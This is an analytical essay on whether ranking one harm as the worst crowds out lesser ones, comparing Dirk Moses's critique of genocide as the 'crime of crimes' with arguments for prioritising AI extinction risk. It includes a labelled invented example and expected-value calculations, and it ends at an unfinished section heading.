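# Does ranking one harm as the worst draw attention away from lesser harms? Genocide among atrocity crimes and extinction among AI risks

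## What is being ranked, and what crowding out would mean

Lawyers use the term "atrocity crimes" for three categories of international crime: genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Genocide has the worst reputation of the three, and lawyers, historians and journalists often call it the "crime of crimes". In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), some researchers and company heads similarly treat human extinction as the risk to prevent before any other. Critics make much the same complaint about both rankings. The historian A. Dirk Moses argues in *The Problems of Genocide* that the high rank of genocide hides other killing of civilians, and critics of extinction warnings say they distract from harm AI already does.

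Whether the evidence supports either complaint depends on what makes a harm rank first on each list and what counts as crowding out the others.

### Genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes

The Polish lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in 1944. The United Nations (UN) General Assembly recognised it as a crime in 1946, and the Genocide Convention of 1948 gave it the definition that international courts still use. The UN's *Definitions of Genocide and Related Crimes* divides that definition into a physical and a mental element. The physical element is any of five acts: killing members of a group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically, preventing births within it, or forcibly moving its children to another group. The mental element is an intent to destroy, wholly or partly, a national, ethnic, racial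 or religious group "as such". "As such" means that the group itself must be the target. A man who kills a dozen neighbours of one religion in a quarrel over land, without intending to destroy the religious group, has not committed genocide.

The definition of genocide was a compromise among states, and it is narrower than everyday usage. It leaves out political groups, so a campaign to wipe out communists, to take Moses's example, would not count. An intent to erase a group's culture or scatter its members is not enough either.

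A recent case of genocide shows how much the finding depends on intent. In November 2026 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide in 2017 against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Myanmar is the first state that the court has found responsible for genocide (Bragg, 2026, *Myanmar becomes first state found responsible for genocide by UN court*). *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* reports that the court accepted that at least 10,000 people died, that more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh and that the violence wholly or partly destroyed some 392 villages. The vote was nine to six. The six dissenters did not doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they disagreed with the majority about intent. A court may infer genocidal intent only where no other reasonable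 explanation fits the conduct, and the dissenters thought that forced displacement or collective punishment would each fit. If two judges in the majority had sided with them, the court would not have found genocide, even though the deaths and destruction would have been the same.

The definition of genocide sets no minimum number of deaths. Four of the five acts it lists need not kill anyone. For the other act, killing, the International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes*, which helps the court's judges apply its founding treaty, requires that the perpetrator killed "one or more persons". The killer must also intend to destroy the group, and the killing must either belong to a manifest pattern of similar acts or be capable of destroying the group by itself. Numbers still matter indirectly, because the part of the group that the perpetrator means to destroy has to be "substantial", as the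 United Nations explains, and a large number of victims is evidence of intent. The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) includes the scale of the conduct among the factors for inferring intent.

Crimes against humanity have a different test. The Rome Statute is the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals. It lists acts such as murder, enslavement, deportation, torture and rape, which become crimes against humanity when someone commits them as part of a "widespread or systematic attack" on civilians and knows of the attack (International Criminal Court, 2021). The attack must follow the policy of a state or an organisation. It need not be military, and it can take place in peacetime against a government's own citizens. If a government had its police seize and kill thousands of members of an opposition party, that would be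 a crime against humanity. It would not be genocide, however many members died and even if the government aimed to kill them all, because a party is a political group.

War crimes are serious violations of the law of armed conflict. A soldier who shoots an enemy who has surrendered commits one. One victim is enough, and no plan is required, although the statute gives the court jurisdiction "in particular" over war crimes that form part of a policy or happen on a large scale. An attack that kills civilians incidentally is a war crime under the statute only if the attacker knows that the loss will be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Many civilian deaths therefore fall below even the lowest of the three categories and are not crimes at all, and they include some of the killing that most concerns Moses.

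The Rome Statute describes genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression alike as "the most serious crimes of concern to the international community", without ranking them. Under the *Elements of Crimes*, one act can amount to several crimes, so a single massacre may be genocide, a crime against humanity and a war crime. The rank of genocide comes largely from usage and reputation, and Moses himself calls the hierarchy "implicit".

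The boundary between genocide and the harms ranked below it may also be moving. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, argue that the ICJ's new approach makes it hard to tell genocide from crimes against humanity and from ethnic cleansing, the expulsion of a group from a territory. They doubt that this blurring will necessarily strengthen the Genocide Convention's protection. If they are right about the blurring, a rise in the number of articles, studies or trials about genocide could partly reflect a new label for violence that people would earlier have classified differently.

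### Existential risk, catastrophic risk and ordinary AI harms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. People could survive the second kind of outcome, for instance under a worldwide tyranny that uses AI to make its own overthrow impossible. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm that need not end humanity. An engineered pandemic that killed several million people before societies recovered would be an example. There is no agreed figure at which a harm becomes catastrophic. A law that uses the term sets its own threshold, and that threshold applies when discussing the law.

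Ordinary AI harms are those that AI causes now and that fall below any catastrophe threshold. They include discrimination by hiring software, fraud with cloned voices, sexual deepfakes (fabricated intimate images of real people), job loss, and harm to people who confide in chatbots. "Ordinary" refers to where these harms stand in the ranking, not to how they feel to the people who suffer them. They may still be large in total, since a modest harm can reach many people.

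AI risks are ranked by scale and permanence, regardless of intent, so extinction caused by a laboratory's mistake would rank as high as deliberate extinction. Genocide's rank among atrocity crimes depends on the perpetrator's purpose and the type of victim, which makes the two rankings less alike than they first appear.

A crime against humanity can kill far more people than a genocide, so a critic can object that ranking genocide as the worst atrocity crime sometimes puts a smaller slaughter above a larger one. This objection doesn't apply to extinction, which by definition kills everyone. A critic of its rank has to argue from something else, such as how likely it is, how soon it might happen, or how much good attention to it would do.

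The two lists also differ in whether every harm on them has happened. Atrocity crimes are acts people have committed against victims who can, in principle, be named. Extinction has not happened, so ranking it above voice-cloning fraud means comparing a possible loss with an actual one. Two people who agree about how bad extinction would be may still disagree about the ranking because they disagree about how likely it is.

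### Displacement and the threshold effect

"Crowding out" can refer to two effects, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the other.

Displacement happens when a lesser harm gets less concern, coverage, study, money or law than it would have without the focus on the worst one. If a newspaper's only AI reporter spends a month on extinction, she may have no time to write a story about a biased welfare algorithm, even though nobody at the paper thinks that biased algorithms are acceptable.

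The threshold effect happens when people tolerate a harm, or leave it unregulated, because it falls below the line that marks the worst category. This can happen even when the harm gets plenty of attention. For example, an inquiry might spend two years investigating an army's killings and conclude, in findings that fill the front pages, that they were crimes against humanity but not genocide. Foreign governments that had promised to act against genocide might then do nothing. An AI law could have the same effect if it imposed safety duties only on systems able to cause mass deaths, and legislators then considered AI dealt with.

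The word "because" is important in that definition. A law that covers only catastrophic risk leaves out fraud committed with a cloned voice, but older criminal laws against fraud may already cover it. A gap in one statute shows a threshold effect only if no other rule fills the gap and the line helps explain why none does. Legislators might have left the harm unregulated even without the line, out of indifference or under pressure from industry.

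Either effect could show in people's concern, news coverage, scholarship, money or law, which do not all behave alike. Displacement is easiest to picture with money, since a foundation with a fixed budget cannot spend the same pound twice. Even so, a donor who pays for research on extinction may never have meant to pay for research on discrimination, in which case the donation takes no money from that research. Concern is not fixed in amount. A person frightened by extinction warnings might stop worrying about deepfakes, or might become warier of AI altogether. News lies somewhere between, because a front page has limited room but a website has very little limit. A shift in scholarship may take years to appear, because researchers choose a field early and tend to stay in it. Displacement is possible in law because lawmakers have limited time, but law is above all the natural place to look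 for threshold effects, because statutes and treaties contain written thresholds.

### An invented example

The figures below are invented. They describe the articles about AI harms that a country's newspapers publish in one year and in another some years later, after extinction has become a popular subject. Each article counts once, under its main topic.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
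| All articles on AI harms | 100 | 300 |
| Articles on extinction | 10 | 75 |
| Articles on all other harms | 90 | 225 |
| Other harms as a share of the total | 90% | 75% |

A harm's share is the fraction of all attention that it gets, and its level is the absolute amount. In the example, the share of other harms falls from 90% to 75%, while their level rises from 90 to 225. Someone who believes that extinction talk crowds out other harms can cite the fall in share, and someone who disagrees can cite the rise in level. Both figures are correct, but neither shows whether extinction talk took attention away from other harms.

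Displacement is a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Let *A* be the number of articles on other harms that the newspapers published in the later year, which is 225, and let *C* be the number they would have published if extinction had never become a popular topic. Displacement is *C* − *A* when that is above zero. The table gives *A* but not *C*, and each side of the dispute has assumed a value for *C* without saying so.

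Treating the fall in share as a loss means assuming that, without the extinction coverage, the newspapers would still have printed 300 articles on AI harms and 90% of them would have been about other harms. *C* would then be 270, and displacement would be 45 articles. But the newspapers may have made extra room for extinction, and without it would have run fewer articles in total, including the same 225 on other harms. In that case, *C* is 225 and displacement is zero, although the share has fallen just as far.

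The rise from 90 to 225 articles shows that nothing was lost only if coverage of other harms would otherwise have stayed at 90. That is unlikely if, over the same years, millions more people began to use AI and many more of them were harmed by it. With that much more to report, *C* might have been 300 or higher, and the actual 225 would then be a shortfall of at least 75 articles.

*C* could also be lower than 225. Suppose the extinction story led editors to hire their first AI reporters, who also wrote about fraud and deepfakes. Without that story, there might have been only 180 articles on other harms, so the interest in extinction would have added 45. The same table is consistent with this effect, which is the opposite of displacement.

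Nobody can observe *C* directly, so researchers have to estimate it. The cleanest method is an experiment in which researchers show one randomly chosen group a warning about extinction, show another group something neutral, and compare how much each then worries about other harms. The second group stands in for the world without the warning. Studies of newspapers, budgets and parliaments seldom have such a group, so they rely on weaker methods. They might, for example, compare countries where extinction talk surged with countries where it did not, or check whether coverage of other harms fell below its earlier trend just as the surge began. Both methods can mislead if something else changed at the same time, as is usually the case with AI.

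## Dirk Moses's argument that the rank of genocide hides other civilian deaths

Moses's evidence is historical. He traces how genocide acquired its rank as a legal concept, then points to wars in which he thinks the rank did harm. He has no comparison group and does not count articles or measure budgets.

Moses, an Australian historian who edits the *Journal of Genocide Research*, published his first article on genocide in 2000, about colonial violence in Australia. At the time, he thought the concept useful to Indigenous critics of settlement. By about 2010 he had come to see it as an obstacle, because opponents kept answering that Britain had not treated Indigenous Australians as the Nazis treated Jews, and so could not have committed genocide. He set out the resulting argument in his 2021 book, restated it in *Genocide as a Category Mistake* (2023), and defended it in *The Problems of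 Genocide Need to be Taken Seriously* (2025).

### From a rule about war to a crime against groups

Lemkin began his case for the word "genocide" with what he called the Rousseau-Portalis doctrine, which holds that states wage war on sovereigns and armies, not on subjects and civilians. He called genocide the "antithesis" of this doctrine. Moses observes that, on that basis, the crime could have been any war on a population, regardless of who belonged to it.

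Lemkin then narrowed it to attacks on people as members of a national, racial or religious group. Moses gives two reasons. Lemkin thought of humanity as made up of nations, and he cared most about protecting them. He was also responding to wartime politics. The murder of the Jews was getting too little attention, and newspapers in the United States, where he was living, put reports about the Nazi treatment of Jews in small columns at the back. The World Jewish Congress was also at odds with the exiled governments of Poland and Czechoslovakia over who should speak for those countries' Jewish citizens. A single word for the persecution of Christians and the extermination of Jews gave both sides something to campaign for.

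Lemkin's definition covered attacks on a group's liberty, livelihood and honour as well as its members' lives. One participant in the later UN debate objected to such a wide definition, complaining that closing libraries had nothing to do with mass executions. But the definition also restricted who could count as a victim.

In 1947, UN experts including Lemkin drafted a convention. Their commentary accepted that modern war inflicts "more or less severe losses" on civilians, and distinguished these losses from genocide, in which one side aims to exterminate the enemy population and destroys things that are not genuine military objectives. The states that negotiated the final text narrowed the definition further, removing most of what Lemkin had said about persecution and culture. Moses argues that they wanted a crime that would not apply to their colonies, their racial policies at home, their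 treatment of political opponents, or the expulsions then under way in South Asia, the Middle East and Europe. Modelling the crime on the Holocaust achieved this, and also excluded much of Germany's conduct in the Soviet Union, where Moses puts total casualties at 20 million.

In 1949, a year after the Genocide Convention was adopted, the international law professor J. L. Brierly wrote that the words "as such" in its definition excluded "many, probably most, of the famous massacres and persecutions of history". Even killing a whole enemy population, including children, would not necessarily count as genocide.

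*Roundtable XXIV-26* (Dean, Akçam and colleagues, 2023) collects seven scholars' reviews of Moses's book and his reply. One reviewer, the historian Ned Richardson-Little, points out that in the negotiations over the definition of genocide, the Soviet Union and Britain worked together to keep politics out, while the United States wanted political motives included as a weapon against communism. This is consistent with the claim that states protected their own interests, but it counts against any suggestion that the West designed the definition to hide its own violence.

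### How genocide came to rank first

At the main Nuremberg trial the gravest charge was aggression, not genocide. The American prosecutor Robert Jackson called aggression "the supreme international crime" because it contained the evil of all the others. Moses gives two reasons why it lost that rank. States could not agree on a definition of aggression until 2010, partly because they wanted to keep the right to strike first. American military prosecutors also concentrated on atrocities against civilians in twelve further trials at Nuremberg between 1946 and 1949. By then Lemkin was promoting genocide as "the crime of crimes", in competition with the ideas of human rights and crimes against humanity.

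Moses emphasizes the opening speech at one of those twelve trials, in which the defendants were officers of the Einsatzgruppen, the SS units that shot Jews and others in the conquered Soviet territories. The prosecutor, Benjamin Ferencz, told the court that killing defenceless civilians in war may be a war crime but is also part of a graver crime, "genocide, or a crime against humanity". Moses reads this as ranking genocide first. It can be read at least as well as ranking genocide and crimes against humanity together above war crimes.

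The academic study of genocide brought a further change. In a 1976 book that Moses regards as the field's founding text, the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz defined genocide as a state's destruction of "innocent people". Leo Kuper, another sociologist, later distinguished massacres of a helpless group used as a scapegoat from massacres in a conflict where the victims' side posed some real threat. The Holocaust was the clearest example of a massacre of people who posed no threat. Once scholars and the public pictured genocide this way, a people with rebels among its members looked less innocent, and killing them looked more like politics or war than genocide.

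Moses's argument depends heavily on this last step, which concerns how people imagine genocide more than what the treaty requires. The legal definition does not mention hatred, and Moses accepts that the law allows a finding of genocide inside a civil war. Governments still appeal to the popular picture. A panel appointed by Myanmar's government reported in January 2020 that the Rohingya had provoked an "internal armed conflict", and found no plan to destroy them. Such arguments sometimes fail, as they did when the International Court of Justice ruled against Myanmar.

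### Four claims that need different evidence

Moses's texts contain at least four claims about what the ranking does, and he often makes several of them in one sentence.

Moses's plainest argument is that where people cannot see genocide, "they are less shocked by mass violence against civilians". This is displacement only if they would have been more shocked had the category never existed. His examples include the American bombing of North Korea between 1950 and 1953, which he says killed over 20% of the population, and China's Great Leap Forward, in which he says up to 45 million people died. He asks who talks about either today.

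He also claims that the ranking has a threshold effect, implicitly licensing killing that is not genocide. The law weighs incidental civilian deaths against military gain, so it permits more of them when the target is more important. Philosophers defend this with the doctrine of double effect, under which a person pursuing a moral end may sometimes cause harm that they foresee but do not intend. Moses thinks the stigma of genocide makes such killing look respectable by contrast, because it seems to be driven by strategy rather than hatred. In a war with no end in sight, each strike may pass the law's test while the total number of deaths keeps rising. Moses cites an estimate that 801,000 people had died in America's wars since 2001, about 335,000 of them civilians.

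Moses also argues that because a finding of genocide may bring recognition or intervention, victims' advocates present what happened as genocide and make it resemble the Holocaust, with passive victims and perpetrators moved only by hate. The accused government answers that it is fighting rebels or terrorists, and both sides concentrate on the label. Moses sees this in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, although the International Criminal Court's arrest warrants are for war crimes and crimes against humanity. In a sympathetic review, *The Stories We Tell Ourselves about Peace and Genocide*, Boisen (2026) similarly argues that in South Africa's case against Israel, the court can answer the question of genocide only with yes or no, and other attacks on civilians are overlooked. The pressure to claim genocide can also divide the victims of one conflict. In 2018 Rwanda persuaded the UN to rename its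 day of reflection on the 1994 genocide so that the title named only the Tutsi. Moses thinks this lowers the standing of the Hutu whom Hutu extremists killed.

Finally, Moses claims that the focus on genocide hides a cause that genocide shares with crimes against humanity, war crimes and lawful bombing. He calls this cause permanent security.

Moses does not always describe these effects as intended. In 2023 he wrote that the preoccupation with genocide licenses other killing "inadvertently", and in 2025 that the gaps in the Convention were "no accident". Both can be true if governments narrowed the law on purpose and scholars and campaigners later spread the ranking without seeing the harm it did.

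### Ohlendorf's defence and permanent security

Moses takes the term "permanent security" from Otto Ohlendorf, who commanded Einsatzgruppe D, a unit that killed Jews in southern Ukraine, Moldova and the Caucasus. At his trial, Ohlendorf maintained that the killings had been necessary for Germany's safety. The prosecutor put it to him that genocide was the only rational reason for killing children. Ohlendorf replied that the order had aimed at "permanent security", because the children would grow up and, since the Germans had killed their parents, would be as dangerous as the parents had been.

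Ordinary security deals with existing and imminent threats, but a state seeking permanent security also tries to remove threats that might appear in twenty years, which means attacking people who have done nothing. Any member of the feared group might one day become an enemy, so the state treats the whole group as guilty and stops separating fighters from civilians. It can never finish, because nobody can be certain about the future and each attack makes new enemies who seem to confirm the fear. Moses finds the same reasoning in Talaat Pasha, the Ottoman leader who in 1916 defended deporting the Armenians on the ground that those "innocent today might be guilty tomorrow". North American settlers who killed Indigenous children expressed it in the saying "nits make lice", meaning that the children would grow up to be enemies.

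Moses divides permanent security into an illiberal and a liberal kind. A regime pursuing the illiberal kind protects one people within a territory by killing or expelling those it fears, and the Holocaust is the extreme case. Those pursuing the liberal kind aim to make the world safe for "humanity" or civilisation, typically through bombing, blockade and colonial rule, and usually regard the civilian deaths as regrettable side effects. Moses counts the American war in Vietnam as liberal permanent security because Vietnam posed no direct threat to Americans and the war's supporters justified it by the fear that communism would spread from country to country.

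Elsewhere in his cross-examination, Ohlendorf compared his shootings with the Allied bombing of German cities. The prosecutor let himself be drawn into that comparison and never examined the idea of permanent security. The judges wrote that even the atomic bomb had been meant "to overcome military resistance". Moses agrees that the court had to reject Ohlendorf's plea, because accepting it would have let any paranoid government set aside the laws of war. But he objects that killing hundreds of thousands of civilians was now criminal when done to avert a future threat but legitimate when done to win a war, and that American planners later bombed Korea and Indochina on those terms.

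This history supports the licence claim less strongly than Moses needs. The judges excused bombing on grounds of military necessity, an idea much older than the concept of genocide. States had failed to ratify rules on air warfare drawn up in 1923, and Moses himself notes that all sides ignored them in the Second World War, before any treaty made genocide a crime. Much of the licence therefore already existed. Moses could answer that the new crime made the licence harder to challenge, which may be true but is a smaller claim.

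### Biafra, East Pakistan, Vietnam and the Yazidis

Moses says that two wars of secession first led him to the argument. From 1967 to 1970 Biafra fought to leave Nigeria, and in 1971 East Pakistan broke away from Pakistan to become Bangladesh. He puts the civilian dead across both wars at "millions". In each war the secessionists alleged genocide, and the government replied that it was putting down a rebellion, which was an internal matter. Most UN members accepted this. Many people at the time also thought that neither war looked like the Holocaust.

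Moses's own account complicates the lesson. Moses writes that there was "widespread public support for the independence cause" and that people accepted that genocidal violence was taking place, so the public was not looking away. These wars are at most evidence of a threshold effect among governments, which had another reason to stay out because the UN Charter bars intervention in a state's internal conflicts unless they threaten peace. Neglect by scholars in later decades is a separate question, which can be tested by counting what genocide journals study.

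Moses's figures for Vietnam are the largest he gives for any single American war. The United States dropped eight times more bomb tonnage on Indochina than it had dropped in the Second World War, including over two million tons on Laos, and killed two to three million people, mainly civilians. Yet Vietnam is an odd example of inattention, because Moses says that Western publics "recoiled in horror" from what they saw on television and that air forces then moved to guided missiles. The war fits the licence claim better, because in his account the outcry changed the weapons but armies went on accepting civilian deaths they could foresee. US forces were responsible for almost half the civilian casualties in Afghanistan in 2019.

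The Yazidi case comes closest to a controlled comparison. A UN commission of inquiry on Syria had issued several reports on the crimes of all sides in the civil war. In June 2016 it issued a report accusing the armed group Islamic State of genocide against the Yazidis, a religious minority in Iraq and Syria. According to Moses, "only this one made headlines", although the Syrian government had killed far more civilians than Islamic State. The reports came from the same commission and covered the same war, and the main difference Moses sees is the word genocide.

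Moses mentions other differences, such as Islamic State's spectacular cruelty and the offer by Amal Clooney, a well-known lawyer, to represent survivors. He judges that the status and rarity of a genocide finding mattered more, but he cites individual news stories and no count of coverage. Even if he is right, the comparison would show that the word "genocide" brought attention to the Yazidis, not that it took attention away from the Syrian government's victims. The reports about those victims might have gone just as unread without it. In the terms of the newspaper example, Moses has *A*, the coverage those reports received, but no estimate of *C*, the coverage they would have received otherwise.

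Moses's example of Yemen has a different problem. In December 2016 Samantha Power, the American ambassador to the UN, listed the Syrian city of Aleppo with Rwanda and Srebrenica among the events that "define modern evil". Neither she nor British diplomats used such language about Saudi Arabia, which was bombing Yemen and blockading its main port. Moses reports that 85,000 children starved to death as a result. He notes that the diplomats did not speak of genocide "or even of international crimes". If they avoided the lesser term too, their countries' alliance with Saudi Arabia, which bought Western arms, explains their silence better than the rank of genocide does.

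Moses picked these cases because the killing was large and the response, in his view, was inadequate. Cases chosen that way can show how governments reasoned and that a mechanism is possible, but not how common it is, because he does not compare them with atrocities that drew a strong response without the genocide label or a weak one with it. A fairer test would compare atrocities of similar size and politics, or give randomly chosen readers the same account with and without the word "genocide", as one experiment does.

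### Does intent matter?

Many of Moses's critics think that genocide deserves its rank. The historian Taner Akçam, who otherwise admires the book, asks why the law should not grade mass killing as it grades homicide, with murder above manslaughter. Moses asks in the book what difference it makes to civilians whether they are killed with genocidal or military intent. Erin Mosely, a historian of Rwanda, answers that it makes a great deal of difference to some survivors. She quotes Francine Niyitegeka, a Tutsi survivor, on her shame at having felt hunted all her life "just because of what I am". The survivor of an air raid may have lost as many relatives, but she can expect the raids to stop when the war ends.

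Moses responds to this argument, which defenders of the Allied bombing made around 1970. They said that the bombing ended with the war, while the Nazis would have gone on killing Jews after a victory. Moses replies that this distinction fails once war becomes permanent. His reply is good for occupations and drone campaigns that last for decades, but weaker for wars that end.

Moses took a milder position in 2023 than in his book. He told his reviewers that the law could keep its separate crimes, and asked instead that people drop the phrase "crime of crimes" and recognise the criminality of blockades, embargoes and bombing that harm civilians. This gives Akçam most of what he wanted. Akçam's comparison with homicide does not settle whether the lesser crimes are neglected, because courts that rank murder above manslaughter still try people for manslaughter. A ranking does harm if the lesser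 crimes go unnoticed or unpunished, and only evidence can show whether they do.

### Does security explain enough?

Reviewers have been more critical of Moses's idea of permanent security than of his complaint about ranking. Frank Biess, a historian of modern Germany, thinks that applying one concept to 500 years of history hides important differences. He also doubts that a court could tell a reasonable wish for security from a pathological one. Mosely expects governments to quibble over "legitimate security concerns" just as they now quibble over genocide.

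Edward Westermann, who has written on Hitler's police battalions, challenges the testimony of Ohlendorf, the key witness. Ohlendorf's lawyer could not deny the killings, so he argued presumed self-defence, and Westermann regards "permanent security" as a pretext taken from that defence. The minutes of the Wannsee conference, at which senior Nazis discussed the murder of Europe's Jews, describe Jews in terms of biology and disease. Another historian, Michael Wildt, adds that fear of future enemies cannot explain the Nazis' obsession with "racial hygiene" or their "euthanasia" killings.

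Moses replies that he never denied the role of race. He argues that a regime first defines a group by race and then comes to see it as a threat, and that prejudice without this sense of threat does not lead to mass killing. He also cites statements made outside the courtroom. In an October 1943 speech, the SS leader Heinrich Himmler said that if Jews had remained in German cities as "secret saboteurs", the country would probably have sunk to its condition of 1916–17. Hitler told senior officers in May 1944 that removing the Jews had removed any possible "revolutionary cell". Moses calls these beliefs delusional, but the statements show that the security motive was not simply a lawyer's invention. They do not rebut Wildt's point about the euthanasia killings.

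Moses proposes to identify permanent security by its results. When security measures lead to armed conflict and mass civilian death, he writes, "we are likely witnessing permanent security in action". This test is easy to apply, but it weakens his theory, because if we recognise permanent security by mass civilian death, the claim that permanent security lies behind mass civilian death is close to true by definition. Biess notices a related inconsistency in that Moses explains Nazi violence by what the perpetrators thought they were doing but judges drone strikes by their effects. Of Moses's four claims, the one about a concealed common cause has the least support. The other three don't depend on it, since genocide could draw attention away from bombing even if the two had entirely different causes.

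### The place of the Holocaust

Westermann also argues that Moses turns the murder of the Jews into a by-product of empire. He thinks this comes dangerously close to the German historian Ernst Nolte's suggestion that the Nazis may have acted because they saw themselves as potential victims. In *Beispielhafte Opfer und permanente Sicherheit*, Moses discusses two writers who defend a sharp separation between the Holocaust and other genocides. Götz Aly contrasts the Holocaust, which he considers irrational, with colonial genocides, which he considers rational responses to resistance. Dan Diner grants that all human suffering is equally terrible but calls the Holocaust an "absolute" genocide. Moses objects that the word "absolute" brings back the hierarchy.

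Moses replies to Westermann that Nolte treated the Nazi fantasy of a Jewish enemy as partly real, while Moses himself treats it as a fantasy that motivated people to kill. In his 2025 essay, he calls the Holocaust the "apogee" of illiberal permanent security and says it is not "just another case of genocide."

The dispute over Lemkin has been angrier. In a Hebrew exchange (Bartov, Moses and Loeffler, *רוויזיה לרצח עם*, 2022), the historian Omer Bartov took Moses's book to mean that Lemkin had coined the word "genocide" out of Zionist motives, to single out the Holocaust as the only true genocide. On Bartov's reading of the book, Lemkin had thereby legitimised violence elsewhere, including the displacement of the Palestinians in 1948. Moses called this reading fundamentally mistaken and conspiratorial. In the book, as quoted by Westermann, Moses wrote that "if anyone is to blame for the problems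 of genocide, it is Lemkin". By 2025 he gave Lemkin a smaller role, emphasised the role of states, and found no evidence that Lemkin or Israeli diplomats had steered them.

Readers can accept part of Moses's argument about ranking whether or not they think the Holocaust was unique. If it had no equal, it is a poor standard for judging other atrocities, because none of them will meet it.

### Would victims be worse off without the word?

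Akçam also objects on practical grounds that giving up the word "genocide" would take away victims' most powerful weapon for winning recognition. He observes that the word connects Armenians in Argentina, Russia and China who may share no language or faith. Moses replies that for most groups the comparison with the Holocaust is "a losing bet", because their cases will not resemble it, their claims usually fail, and outsiders then forget them. He would add a new convention making permanent security a crime, though he concedes that states are unlikely to consent to one.

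Moses offers the Yazidi example as evidence for his own view, but it supports Akçam's at least as well. If the finding of genocide did produce the headlines, the word "genocide" did for the Yazidis what Akçam says it can do.

Some critics would rather repair the concept of genocide than abandon it. The sociologist Martin Shaw wants to clarify how it relates to war. In *Genocide – A Redeemable Concept?*, Moses (2024) writes that he and Shaw agree on the essence of genocide, the targeted destruction of an enemy's civilian population as opposed to its armed forces. Defining the crime that way would return to the rule Lemkin started from. The definition could cover deliberate attacks on civilians of any group, although incidental deaths from bombing might still fall outside it.

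Mosely would keep genocide's rank and raise the standing of other atrocities. Her remedy works only if total public concern can grow. If it cannot, raising one atrocity will take attention from another, and Moses has reason to start with genocide, which ranks highest.

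## The argument for putting existential AI risk first

While genocide came to be ranked as the worst atrocity crime through treaty negotiations, trials and scholarship, extinction is ranked as the worst AI risk mainly because of a moral argument that philosophers made about nuclear war before they applied it to AI.

### Parfit, Bostrom and Ord

In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare two wars, one that kills 99% of the world's people and one that kills everyone. If we count only the dead, the second war is about 1% worse than the first, but Parfit thought it many times worse. The survivors of the first war could rebuild over some centuries, while after the second nobody would be left to have children and there would be no later generations. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the case for putting existential risk first, opens *High risk, low reward* with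 this comparison.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped found the study of existential risk, put numbers on this idea in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). He imagined a future he considered modest, in which a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. If each person lives for a century, that makes 10<sup>16</sup> (ten million billion) lives. Multiplying the number of lives by the change in probability, he concluded that lowering the chance of losing this future by a millionth of one percentage point has an expected value of at least a hundred million lives.

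He also drew from the argument a rule he called Maxipok, under which people trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In an earlier paper he had written that for people who want to maximise total wellbeing, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) quotes this line and disagrees with it.

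Toby Ord worked on global poverty before he turned to existential risk. He had pledged to give away at least a tenth of his income and founded a society for others who would do the same. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) writes that he was slow to turn to the future when there was so much suffering in the present. He changed his mind because he came to think the risks to humanity's future were "just as real and just as urgent" as present suffering, and more neglected. He adds that people not yet born may be even less able to protect themselves from us than the dispossessed are today.

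Ord restricts his book to existential risks and sets aside those that "fall short of this bar", including a new dark age from which humanity would recover. He writes that a nuclear war with North Korea would be a terrible disaster, but it mostly falls outside his subject because the country's arsenal is too small to threaten humanity's long-term prospects. This restriction only sets the scope of the book, and Ord doesn't suggest that anyone should tolerate such a war. But if governments or foundations used the same criterion to decide which disasters deserved a response, those that didn't meet it would go without one.

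### The 2023 statement

The best-known public version of the case is weaker than Bostrom's. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to make it "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks" to reduce the chance that AI causes human extinction. Its two examples of those other risks were nuclear war and pandemics. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta.

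The word "alongside" puts extinction from AI among other large risks without ranking it first. The sentence doesn't mention ordinary AI harms, so someone could sign it and still think discrimination by software is just as urgent. The press release calls it "crucial" to address the harm AI already does. Critics who object to ranking extinction above everything else are therefore objecting to Maxipok, which many signatories may never have accepted.

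Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) question even the weaker claim that extinction from AI is a global priority. They argue that a global priority should be one of the most important and urgent problems humanity faces.

### Eight million lives in expectation

Much of the case for priority doesn't depend on future generations. About eight billion people are alive today. If a piece of safety work lowered the chance of AI killing all of them by 0.1 percentage points, from 10% to 9.9%, it would save eight million lives in expectation (8 billion × 0.001). The work would almost certainly make no difference, but it would have a one in a thousand chance of saving everyone.

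The expected number of lives saved is 8 billion × *p* × *f*, where *p* is the chance of extinction without the work and *f* is the fraction of that chance the work removes.

| Chance of extinction without the work | Lives saved if the work removes 1% of the risk | Lives saved if it removes 0.01% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 5% | 4,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 1% | 800,000 | 8,000 |
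| 0.1% | 80,000 | 800 |

Whether the safety work is a good use of money depends on its cost. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save one life from malaria. At that price, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. If the safety work also costs $1 billion, it costs $125 per life saved in the best case in the table and $1.25 million in the worst. To match the bed nets, it has to lower the chance of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, which is one four-thousandth of a 10% risk but one fortieth of a 0.1% risk.

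Nobody has measured *f* for any programme of AI safety work. Researchers can test whether a method makes a model behave better, but they can't measure how much it reduces the risk of extinction. Supporters therefore have to rely on judgement to estimate *f*, and in the table an error in that estimate can matter as much as an error in the estimate of the risk.

### How likely and how near

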